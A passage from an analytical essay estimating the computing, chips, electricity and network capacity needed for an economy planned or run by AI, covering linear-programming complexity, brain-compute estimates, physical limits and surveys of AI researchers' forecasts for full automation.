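The calculation so far assumes that planners already know what to produce and how to produce it. Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) is about finding the best plan among all the possible ones. The method is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939 for problems such as dividing work among machines. It finds the quantities that give the highest total value without using more of anything than is available. With n quantities to choose, m limits to respect and an acceptable error of ε,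 Shalizi gives the number of operations as proportional to:

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Shalizi takes the figure of 12 million products from the economist Alec Nove's account of the Soviet economy. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to count the same coat in two places as two products. With 1,000 places, the number of products, n, becomes 12 billion.

If m grows along with n, the work grows as n^3.5, so solving for 1,000 times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012 a desktop computer needed a few minutes to solve for 12 million variables. Shalizi generously assumed it took one second, so the full plan would take about 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years.

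Faster machines change this figure a great deal. The table below assumes a desktop that does 10^11 operations per second and takes between one second and five minutes to solve the small problem. The AI cluster has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size that companies reached in 2024, and does about 10^20 low-precision operations per second. At the higher precision that planning software normally uses, the cluster is roughly 20 times slower.

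| Calculation | Operations | At 10^18 per second | AI cluster at 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up: 10 million products, 100 passes | 10^11 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 nanosecond |
| Best plan: 12 billion variables, scaled up from a desktop | 3 × 10^21 to 10^24 | 1 hour to 11 days | 30 seconds to 3 hours |
| Best plan: Shalizi's formula taken as a literal count | about 10^37 | 230 billion years | 2.3 billion years |

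The last row sets m equal to n and the error to one in a million. This row is a misuse of the formula, which gives an upper limit that holds even for the hardest problems. Taken literally, the formula would also mean that the 10^18 machine needs several years for the problem that a desktop solved in minutes. This is why Shalizi scaled up from a real computer.

The top and bottom rows differ by 26 powers of ten. About three come from planning for 1,000 places, about 13 from the gap between the upper limit and what software achieves in practice, and about ten from choosing a plan instead of adding up the inputs for a given one. *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012), a reply to readers who cited Cockshott, argues that adding up is at best one step, which planners would have to repeat many times to find a good plan. Shalizi is right that these are different problems, because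 if a chair can be made of wood or steel, the table of inputs cannot be filled in until someone has chosen.

### What current software can do

Much faster methods now exist for at least some problems, though Shalizi saw no good reason to expect them. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues built a solver at Google that got within 1% of the best answer on eight of eleven very large problems, each within six days on one machine (*PDLP*, 2025). Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck then solved ten of the eleven (*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, 2026). They also solved a problem with 13.6 billion variables, slightly more than in Shalizi's plan, in 32 minutes on 76 graphics chips.

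The older methods behind Shalizi's formula solve a huge set of equations at every step. The newer methods multiply the table by a list of trial quantities, adjust the quantities and repeat. Each pass therefore takes only a few times as much computing as one of Cottrell and Cockshott's, but the newer methods need many more passes. One shipping problem that Deza and colleagues solved probably took at least 200,000 passes.

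This allows a rough estimate for a whole economy. A plan with 12 billion variables and 100 inputs for each has 1.2 × 10^12 filled cells. Four operations per cell on each of a million passes comes to about 5 × 10^18 operations. A machine that does 10^18 operations per second could finish the arithmetic in about five seconds, but fetching the numbers from memory would probably make the whole run take hours.

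The estimate could still be far too low, because the difficulty of these problems depends more on their structure than on their size. The 13.6-billion-variable problem was artificial, with only two million limits and three filled cells per variable. A real plan would need a limit for every product in every place, and nearly all of its parts would compete for the same workers. Deza and colleagues' solver needed eight hours for one problem with 32 million variables and failed on another of the same size. So 1,000 years is no longer a good estimate for the full plan, but nobody has shown that a few hours would be enough.

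Companies already do some planning on this scale. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) describes commercial systems that repeatedly solve problems with billions of variables. These problems split into one small block per user, which makes them much easier to solve than a national plan.

Cockshott is more optimistic still. Dapprich and Greenwood cite his projection that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes, though he had tested the method only on small made-up economies. Cwik and Engelhardt reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that a computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need 108,529 years to distribute 373 million goods among 8.2 billion consumers. They assume that a person's desire for any good can depend on how much they have of every other good. Owning a ball does make a baseball bat more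 useful, but owning a different brand of shampoo does not. If each good affected only 100 others, the same calculation would take about 11 days. Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal avoids this calculation because people would choose their own goods in shops.

### What faster machines do not settle

Hayek's objection applies however fast the computer is. He gave the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such people know things they could not easily write down, or that stop being true before anyone could report them.

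Dapprich and Greenwood reply that planners could leave such decisions to people on the spot and send them "shadow prices". The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much one more unit of it would add to the value of the whole plan. A factory manager who knows the shadow price of copper can decide whether to switch to aluminium without knowing why copper is scarce. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) applies Kantorovich's mathematics to an economy in which no human works. A plan is optimal if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Central planning and competing profit-seekers can therefore reach the same result, and a fully automated society could use either. But this holds for a simplified economy that does not change over time, and as far as anyone knows, calculating the prices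 takes as much computing as calculating the plan.

Machine learning weakens Hayek's objection further. Programs now recognise faces and write fluent prose although nobody can fully state the rules for either, so planners may not need people to put all their knowledge into words. Some socialists want to use machine learning to predict demand from past purchases. That should work well for products like bread, but new products have no past purchases to learn from, and programs cannot learn from information that no one has recorded.

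*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) argues for a stricter limit, concluding that no general procedure can decide, for every possible economy and goal, whether some allocation would achieve the goal. This does not rule out answering the question for particular economies. Similarly, no procedure can decide whether every possible computer program will ever stop, but programmers can still check many particular programs.

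People also have reasons to lie. A Soviet factory manager who admitted to spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, audits and fines made exaggeration unprofitable, but the auditor had an independent signal of the truth, which real planners often lack. Sensors and automatic records would help planners measure quantities such as electricity use, but they would help less with estimating the most a factory could produce.

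Someone also has to decide what the plan should maximise. The computer needs a value for every product to calculate whether making more nappies is worth making fewer towels. Citizens could vote on broad priorities, but not on 12 million products. For consumer goods, Cockshott and Cottrell propose letting shoppers decide. Planners would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything left over, then expand production of goods whose prices were high compared with the labour needed to make them. This is a good method for towels and nappies, but planners could not use it to decide how much to spend on hospitals or on cutting pollution. People would still have to settle those questions through politics.

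Finally, linear programming assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, which isn't true of much real production. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and half a steel mill produces nothing. No general method reliably finds the best plan when there are many such all-or-nothing choices. Airlines schedule flights by computer every day, though, so planners might still find good plans without proof that they were the best. Shalizi adds that large fixed costs also cause trouble for markets, by encouraging monopolies.

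There is little evidence to settle how planning compares with markets. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, the planner did much better than the market, with an average loss of 0.10 against 0.31. But he warns that the design favours the planner, since about 40% of industries in a typical simulated market had no firms. He concludes that the difficult questions are about data, incentives and conflicting goals. The calculations above support this conclusion, and computing power is no longer the main obstacle to degree (a).

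### The computing needed for mental work

Degrees (b) and (c) need far more computing. One way to estimate how much is to ask what it would take to match the human brain. One method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 operations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

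Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second are enough to do what a brain does. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These estimates cover only the hardware, not whether anyone can write software with a worker's skills.

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. If they work 2,000 hours a year on average, about 800 million are at work at any given moment, so computers running day and night would need to replace only that many. At 10^15 operations per second per worker, the total is about 10^24 operations per second.

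The cost of running today's AI gives a second estimate. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each new token takes about two operations for every parameter in use, the parameters being the numbers that the model learned in training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and produces ten tokens a second, somewhat faster than a person talks, therefore does:

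2 × 10^11 × 10 = 2 × 10^12 operations per second

AI companies mostly keep the size of their best models secret, and nobody knows how many tokens an average job would take, so the table uses a wide range for both.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second, per worker | For 800 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Model using 10 billion parameters, 10 tokens a second | 2 × 10^11 | about 10^20 |
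| Model using 100 billion parameters, 10 tokens a second | 2 × 10^12 | about 10^21 |
| Model using 1 trillion parameters, 100 tokens a second | 2 × 10^14 | about 10^23 |
| Brain, low | 10^13 | about 10^22 |
| Brain, middle | 10^15 | about 10^24 |
| Brain, high | 10^17 | about 10^26 |

The middle estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000. The estimates from current models are probably too low for degree (b), because these models cannot yet do every mental job, and models that could might be larger or have to run for longer on each task. AI agents also often try several approaches at once and reread long documents, which multiplies the computing they need. The brain estimates could be too high, since much of the brain handles sight, movement and bodily functions that an AI accountant would not need. A robot would need some of these, so the brain is a better guide to degree (c).

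Other corrections are smaller. Counting only office workers would cut the totals by less than a factor of ten. Chips that run language models are often idle until data arrives, which could raise the capacity needed by about the same factor.

Planning would need far less computing than even the lowest total. If the estimate of 5 × 10^18 operations for a national plan is right, recalculating the plan every day would take an average of about 6 × 10^13 operations per second, less than Carlsmith's middle figure for a single brain.

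The society's mental work would plausibly require between about 10^20 and 10^26 operations per second, with a small chance that even 10^26 would be too few. The top of this range is about 20 doublings above the bottom. If the computing power the society could afford doubled every two years, going from the bottom to the top would take about 40 years, so this uncertainty alone could move the date when there is enough computing power from well before 2050 to well after it.

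## Can the chips, power and networks be supplied?

The world's AI chips already provide more computing power than the lower estimates of what its mental work would require. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures this power in "H100-equivalents", converting each type of chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. Replacing 800 million people at work with today's mid-sized language models would take about 10^21, and the low estimate based on the brain is about 10^22. If either estimate is right, the world has enough chips but lacks software that can do the jobs.

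The middle estimate based on the brain is 10^24 and the high one is 10^26, so it still matters how many more chips the world can make, pay for and power.

### The supply and cost of chips

In *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives a higher total than Epoch AI for the end of 2025, at 21.3 million H100-equivalents. If growth has kept up since, there are now roughly 50 to 70 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection from a group known for expecting rapid progress, had the stock growing more slowly, at 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing 1.35-fold and higher production 1.65-fold.

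If the stock of computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would pass 10^24 operations per second in 2029 and 10^26 in 2033. But the world would run short of money and electricity first.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and equipment. If the hardware lasts five years and runs all the time, a dollar buys about 3 × 10^18 operations. Electricity adds about a tenth to the cost.

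One H100 could do the thinking of one person, if Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power is right. Because it would work day and night, it could cover about four and a half jobs, at roughly $2,400 per job per year. That is far below wages in rich countries but more than many people earn in the poorest ones. An AI-dependent society could therefore be affordable in Germany many years before it was affordable in Malawi.

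Supplying the whole world would cost much more. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If hardware lasts five years, that spending would maintain a stock worth $5 trillion, or 10^23 operations per second at today's prices. Without more spending, the price of computing capacity would have to fall 10-fold to reach 10^24 and 1,000-fold to reach 10^26.

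*Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys on AI chips had doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the world could afford 10^24 operations per second by about 2033 and 10^26 by about 2047. If doubling took three years instead, the dates would be about 2036 and 2056.

The outlook for manufacturing is similar. An H100 is so large that a silicon wafer holds only about 60 of them, so a billion would take about 17 million wafers. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, can process roughly that many in a year, but most of its lines make older types of chip. Supplying a billion H100s is therefore feasible with some years of factory building. The high estimate requires a hundred billion, which is out of reach unless each wafer provides far more computing power.

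### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the standard figures for data centres. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total and would use about 3% by 2030.

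The IEA's newest projection, from November 2026, is similar, at roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). This scenario counts policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but leaves out pledges without firm policy behind them (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*).

These projections are hard to reconcile with computing power that more than triples each year. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips also become four times as efficient by then, in line with recent progress, that electricity would support 12 times as much computing. If Epoch AI's trend continued instead, computing power would grow almost 400-fold and use about half as much electricity as the whole world does now. So if the IEA is even roughly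 right, growth has to slow to about 1.6-fold a year. The stock of computing power would still reach about 2 × 10^23 operations per second in 2030, within a factor of about five of the middle brain estimate.

### Powering the world's mental work

The electricity needed to automate all the world's office work depends on the number of operations required, the speed of a chip and the power it draws. The power figure comes from OpenAI's computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that they drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and had the computing power of 1.7 million H100 chips, which is 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The New Carlisle data centre has a capacity of about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so 1.1 is on the low side.

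For the middle brain estimate:

10^24 operations per second ÷ 10^15 per chip = 10^9 chips

10^9 chips × 1.1 kilowatts = 1.1 terawatts

1.1 terawatts × 8,760 hours = about 9,600 TWh a year

This is 34% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Chips would have to be 3.4 times as efficient to cut that share to 10%.

By the same figures, OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 two years later. Efficiency therefore rose by about 32% a year, a rate that would double it every two and a half years. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power OpenAI reported and Nvidia's sales in each year, so the improvement is really that of Nvidia's products at peak speed. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the efficiency of AI chips doubled somewhat more slowly, every three years.

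| Operations per second | H100s needed | Electricity, compared with world use in 2025 | Gain needed to reach a tenth | Years at 32% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10 million | 0.3% | none | 0 |
| 10^23 | 100 million | 3% | none | 0 |
| 10^24 | 1 billion | 34% | 3.4-fold | 4 |
| 10^25 | 10 billion | 3.4 times | 34-fold | 13 |
| 10^26 | 100 billion | 34 times | 340-fold | 21 |

With a doubling every three years, reaching the levels in the last three rows would take 5, 15 and 25 years. The power needed could be several times higher than the table shows, because chips rarely run at their peak speed.

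A tenth of world electricity supply is a large but plausible amount. The IEA expects consumption to grow by 3.6%, or about 1,000 TWh, in 2026. At that rate, the world would add a tenth of its current supply in less than three years. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the agency expects consumption to nearly double by 2050. If supply doubled too, each gain in the table would need to be only half as large.

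Better software could reduce the operations needed for each job. The IEA finds that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least 10-fold a year, far faster than chips have improved. But people keep taking on harder tasks. Generating video or running an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. AI that can do a whole job may well be similarly energy-intensive, so we cannot count on software to solve the problem.

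Degree (c) also needs power for robots. A humanoid robot draws about 500 watts while working. If 800 million were working at any given time, they would use about 3,500 TWh a year, or 12% of today's electricity supply. This estimate is probably too high, since many jobs involve no heavy physical work and many robots would replace machines that already use electricity.

### How much better can chips get?

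The table assumes that chips keep improving for up to 25 years, but for decades engineers have improved them mainly by making transistors smaller, and that method is nearing its limit. In chips sold as "3-nanometre", the gate, the part that switches the current, is about 15 nanometres long. The industry's roadmap has projected that gate length will level off at about 12 nanometres before 2030, because electrons leak through shorter gates even when the switch is off. The cells that store data on the chip have already almost stopped shrinking.

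Engineers can still improve chips in other ways: stacking circuits in layers, putting memory closer to the processor and designing circuits for one kind of calculation. AI chips have also gained a great deal from using shorter numbers, with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, but the numbers cannot get much shorter because each needs at least one bit.

Practically all of today's chips use CMOS technology. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate that the best possible CMOS chip would be about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023. The paper adds up the least energy a chip could use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the least it could lose to leakage. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, chips would reach this limit by about 2042. If it doubled every three years, they would reach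 it by about 2046.

Chips could therefore reach this limit before 2050, but the limit would not rule out even degree (c). If chips reached it and world electricity supply doubled, a tenth of that supply in 2050 could power about 10^26 operations per second, the top of the range. The brain is some evidence that an efficiency gain of this size is physically possible. It runs on about 20 watts, which makes it about 55 times as efficient as an H100-equivalent in OpenAI's data centres, using Carlsmith's middle figure.

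The limit matters more after 2050. Without a new kind of chip, computing power could grow only as fast as the electricity supply or the share of it used for computing. At 2% a year, the electricity supply would grow less than threefold between 2050 and 2100. So if computers are too weak in 2050, another 50 years of chip development may not make them powerful enough.

### Landauer's limit

A deeper limit comes from heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy:

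E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Cooling the chip lowers this minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

Ordinary circuits constantly erase bits. For example, an AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so information has been lost. A single 16-bit operation on an AI chip loses perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 bits, which requires a minimum of about 3 × 10^−18 to 3 × 10^−17 joules. Today's data centres use about 10^−12 joules per operation, or 40,000 to 400,000 times that minimum.

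CMOS will stop becoming more efficient long before it reaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because signals must be much stronger than random thermal noise and charging a chip's wires uses much of its energy. The limit would matter only if another technology replaced CMOS in the 2040s. If that happened and efficiency kept doubling every two and a half to three years, chips would reach the limit between the early 2060s and the early 2080s, so it could constrain computing by 2100 but not by 2050.

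Reversible computing may offer a way past Landauer's minimum, which applies only to erasing information. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything along the way. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. A British start-up, Vaire Computing, has built a test chip that recovers part of the energy in its circuits, but no one sells a reversible processor for AI.

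The most developed designs save energy by running slowly, because the energy lost in each step is proportional to the circuit's switching speed. Running at a tenth of the speed saves about nine-tenths of the energy, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many chips. Hardware now costs about ten times as much as electricity, so the extra chips would cost far more than the energy saved. The trade would make sense if chips were very cheap and power were scarce, which is conceivable by 2100.

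### What is slowing construction in 2026

IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the current constraints on data centres as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). None of the physical limits discussed above is holding data centres back now. Much of the trouble is that power lines and power stations usually take longer to complete than a data centre, which can be running within two to three years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

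The demand is also concentrated in a few places. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese account of the IEA's November report, says that fewer than 100 large AI sites would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak. In some markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. Supplying 3% of world electricity can therefore be easy overall but very hard where the demand is concentrated, such as in one county in Virginia.

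Some American data centre developers are building their own gas-fired power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because they have no grid as backup. They also have to wait for turbines, for which orders rose by 70% in 2025.

Memory is also scarce. AI chips need a fast, expensive kind, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

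The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data-centre projects, largely over concerns about electricity prices and the environment. So far this has not stopped construction. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks industrial projects, counts $160 billion of American data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026, despite efforts to pause or ban them. Local opposition probably moves construction elsewhere more than it stops it, but it would matter a good deal if whole countries opposed new sites.

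Money may be the most serious of these constraints. The IEA points out that data centres now cost more than technology companies can fund themselves, so construction depends on investors' confidence. If investors came to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify the spending, or if borrowing became much more expensive, companies would build fewer data centres, however good the chips were.

A collapse in investment would probably matter much less for 2050 than for 2030. If construction stopped for five years and then resumed at its old pace, every later milestone would arrive about five years late. The telecoms bubble of the late 1990s is an encouraging precedent. Investors lost fortunes on optical fibre that nobody needed yet, but much of it later carried web traffic. Less of an AI build-out would remain useful, because most of the chips would be out of date in five years, although the buildings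 and power lines would last. A worse case is that AI disappoints for decades and investors never come back. The chips would then be feasible but nobody would pay for them, as happened with Moon missions after 1972.

### Getting everyone online

All the designs need networks as well as computers. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and about 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). Users make up 76% of humanity, up from 74% in 2025. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and it is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside.

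3G or better covers 97% of the population, so most people who are offline live within reach of a signal. Cost is a large part of the problem. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the widely used target of 2%.

The number of people offline fell by roughly 5% to 8% in the past year. If it kept falling at that rate, about 300 to 700 million people, or about 3% to 7% of the world, would still be offline in 2050, and hardly anyone would be in 2100.

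The gap does most damage to a global version of degree (a), in which planners need figures from every farm and workshop. A workplace can report with a single shared phone, so planning could work before every individual was online. Degree (b) needs wider access, because people who must deal with an AI to see a doctor or claim a pension can do neither without a connection. Heylighen's global brain also needs wide access, since it can learn only from the people who use it. A single rich country could meet these needs today, and the whole world probably could by 2050 if governments paid to connect the last few per cent.

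Degree (c) depends more on connection quality, because robots that send video to a distant computer need a fast, steady link. 5G covers 86% of people in high-income countries but only 4% in low-income ones, so robots in low-income countries would need to do more of their computing on board.

### How much information can networks carry?

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), the classic study, estimated the capacity of some 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks, between 1986 and 2007, adjusting for how well each one compressed its data. Stored information grew by 23% a year and two-way telecommunications by 28%. By 2007 people could store about 295 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and sent each other 65 exabytes a year. All the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18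 instructions per second, less than a tenth of what one cluster of 100,000 AI chips does now.

Growth has continued at about the same pace. IDC put the world's storage capacity at 6,700 exabytes in 2020, and ITU figures imply that fixed and mobile broadband carried about 7,000 exabytes in 2024. Neither figure is adjusted for compression, so they are only roughly comparable with the older ones. The unadjusted figures imply that traffic grew about 100-fold between 2007 and 2024, or about 30% a year.

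An economic plan would hardly add to this. A daily 100-byte report on each of Shalizi's 12 billion combinations of product and place would total 1.2 terabytes, which one pair of fibres in a modern undersea cable can carry in about half a second. Networks have had enough capacity for degree (a) for years, and the difficulty is getting people to report the truth.

Degree (b) is not much harder if the AI mostly reads and writes. Even at 100 tokens a second for each of 800 million workers, the text would need less than 3 terabits per second, while world traffic averages almost 2,000. Video at 5 megabits per second for each worker would need 4,000 terabits per second, about twice today's total traffic. For degree (c), robots with several cameras might need ten times that, or about 20 times today's traffic. At 30% growth a year, networks would carry that much in about 11 years.

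Individual fibres do have a limit, however. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the capacity of any channel depends on the range of frequencies it uses and on how strong the signal is compared with the noise. Light in a fibre can carry two signals at once, in different polarisations, so:

capacity = 2 × bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise)

An optical fibre with a bandwidth of 10^13 hertz and a signal 30 times as strong as the noise can carry about 10^14 bits per second, or 100 terabits. Doubling the signal strength would add only 20%, and beyond a certain point a stronger signal reduces capacity, because intense light changes how the glass bends it and the signals start to distort one another. Undersea cables already carry 20 terabits per second or more on each pair of fibres, so ordinary fibres could perhaps carry five times as much as they do now.

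Traffic growing at 30% a year would use up a fivefold improvement in six years, so it will reach this limit well before 2050. But the limit applies to each fibre, and companies can lay more. They can also send data over a wider range of colours of light. A Japanese national laboratory did this in 2024 to send 402 terabits per second through a standard fibre. It had already sent more than 20,000 terabits per second through a single fibre with 38 separate cores. Extra capacity will probably get cheaper more slowly than it used to.

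### Delay

The speed of light sets a delay that no invention can remove. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A message to the far side of the world covers 20,000 kilometres, so a question and its answer take at least a fifth of a second by optical fibre. Satellites linked by laser could cut this to about 0.14 seconds, but nothing could bring it much below 0.13.

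This delay would not affect a plan recalculated once a day. For degree (b), a fifth of a second is about the usual pause between speakers in conversation, so an AI on another continent would seem slightly slow to answer but could still do nearly any office job.

A walking robot corrects its balance up to 1,000 times a second. At that rate, a remote computer controlling its balance could be at most 100 kilometres away by fibre, even if its calculations took no time. Robots for degree (c) must therefore handle fast reactions with onboard computers and leave only slower decisions, such as which room to clean next, to a distant data centre. This makes each robot heavier and more expensive and increases its power use, but the robot could stay upright if the network failed.

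## When will machines be able to do the work?

By the lower estimates, the world already has enough chips to do its mental work, but it does not yet have AI and robots that can do every job. Such machines have no past prices to extrapolate, so most predicted arrival dates come from asking AI researchers and experienced forecasters, and a few from extrapolating trends inside the AI companies.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

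The best-known dates come from a survey that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the round of October 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each researcher answered only some of the questions. Two of them concerned machines taking over human work altogether:

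- 1,714 researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- 774 researchers gave dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about feasibility instead of adoption and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

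| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037. Their 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Because the forecast shifted so much in one year, its current date of 2047 is only a rough guide.

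A fourth round followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the result as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The 2023 answers are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most other forecasts of the past 18 months were also too slow.

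### Two questions, 69 years apart

As a group, the researchers put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The two forecasts cannot both be right. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

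The questions differed in small ways. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

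In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. They may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

The jobs that the researchers expected to be automated last don't fit well with the idea that physical work explains the gap. If it did, the HLMI date would forecast degree (b), in which AI does most mental work, and the FAOL date would forecast degree (c), in which machines do nearly all work. But the largest categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and science, with 77, so many of the researchers apparently found it hardest to imagine a machine doing a job like their own. Healthcare, management and the arts completed the top five, which didn't include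 trades such as plumbing or electrical work.

The forecasts also depended on how the questions were asked. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. A 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

### How to pool thousands of opinions

Grace and colleagues got 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves, so it may not be a year that any researcher gave. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tested how much each step affects the result.

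Fitting curves to the answers can badly distort individual forecasts but hardly affects the pooled one. Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the pooled forecast barely changed.

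The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2060 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 91%. The mean is 20%, but the median, or middle answer, is 2%. The real answers for 2060 were lopsided in the same way. For 2080 and 2100 they formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so no single figure represents both.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, gives them equal weight and takes the median:

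| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. Combining the questions at least stops people from quoting only the date they prefer. Of seven articles that cited one or both dates, six gave only the HLMI date. But combining the questions doesn't resolve the contradiction, and 2073 is a compromise between two groups that may have been forecasting different things.

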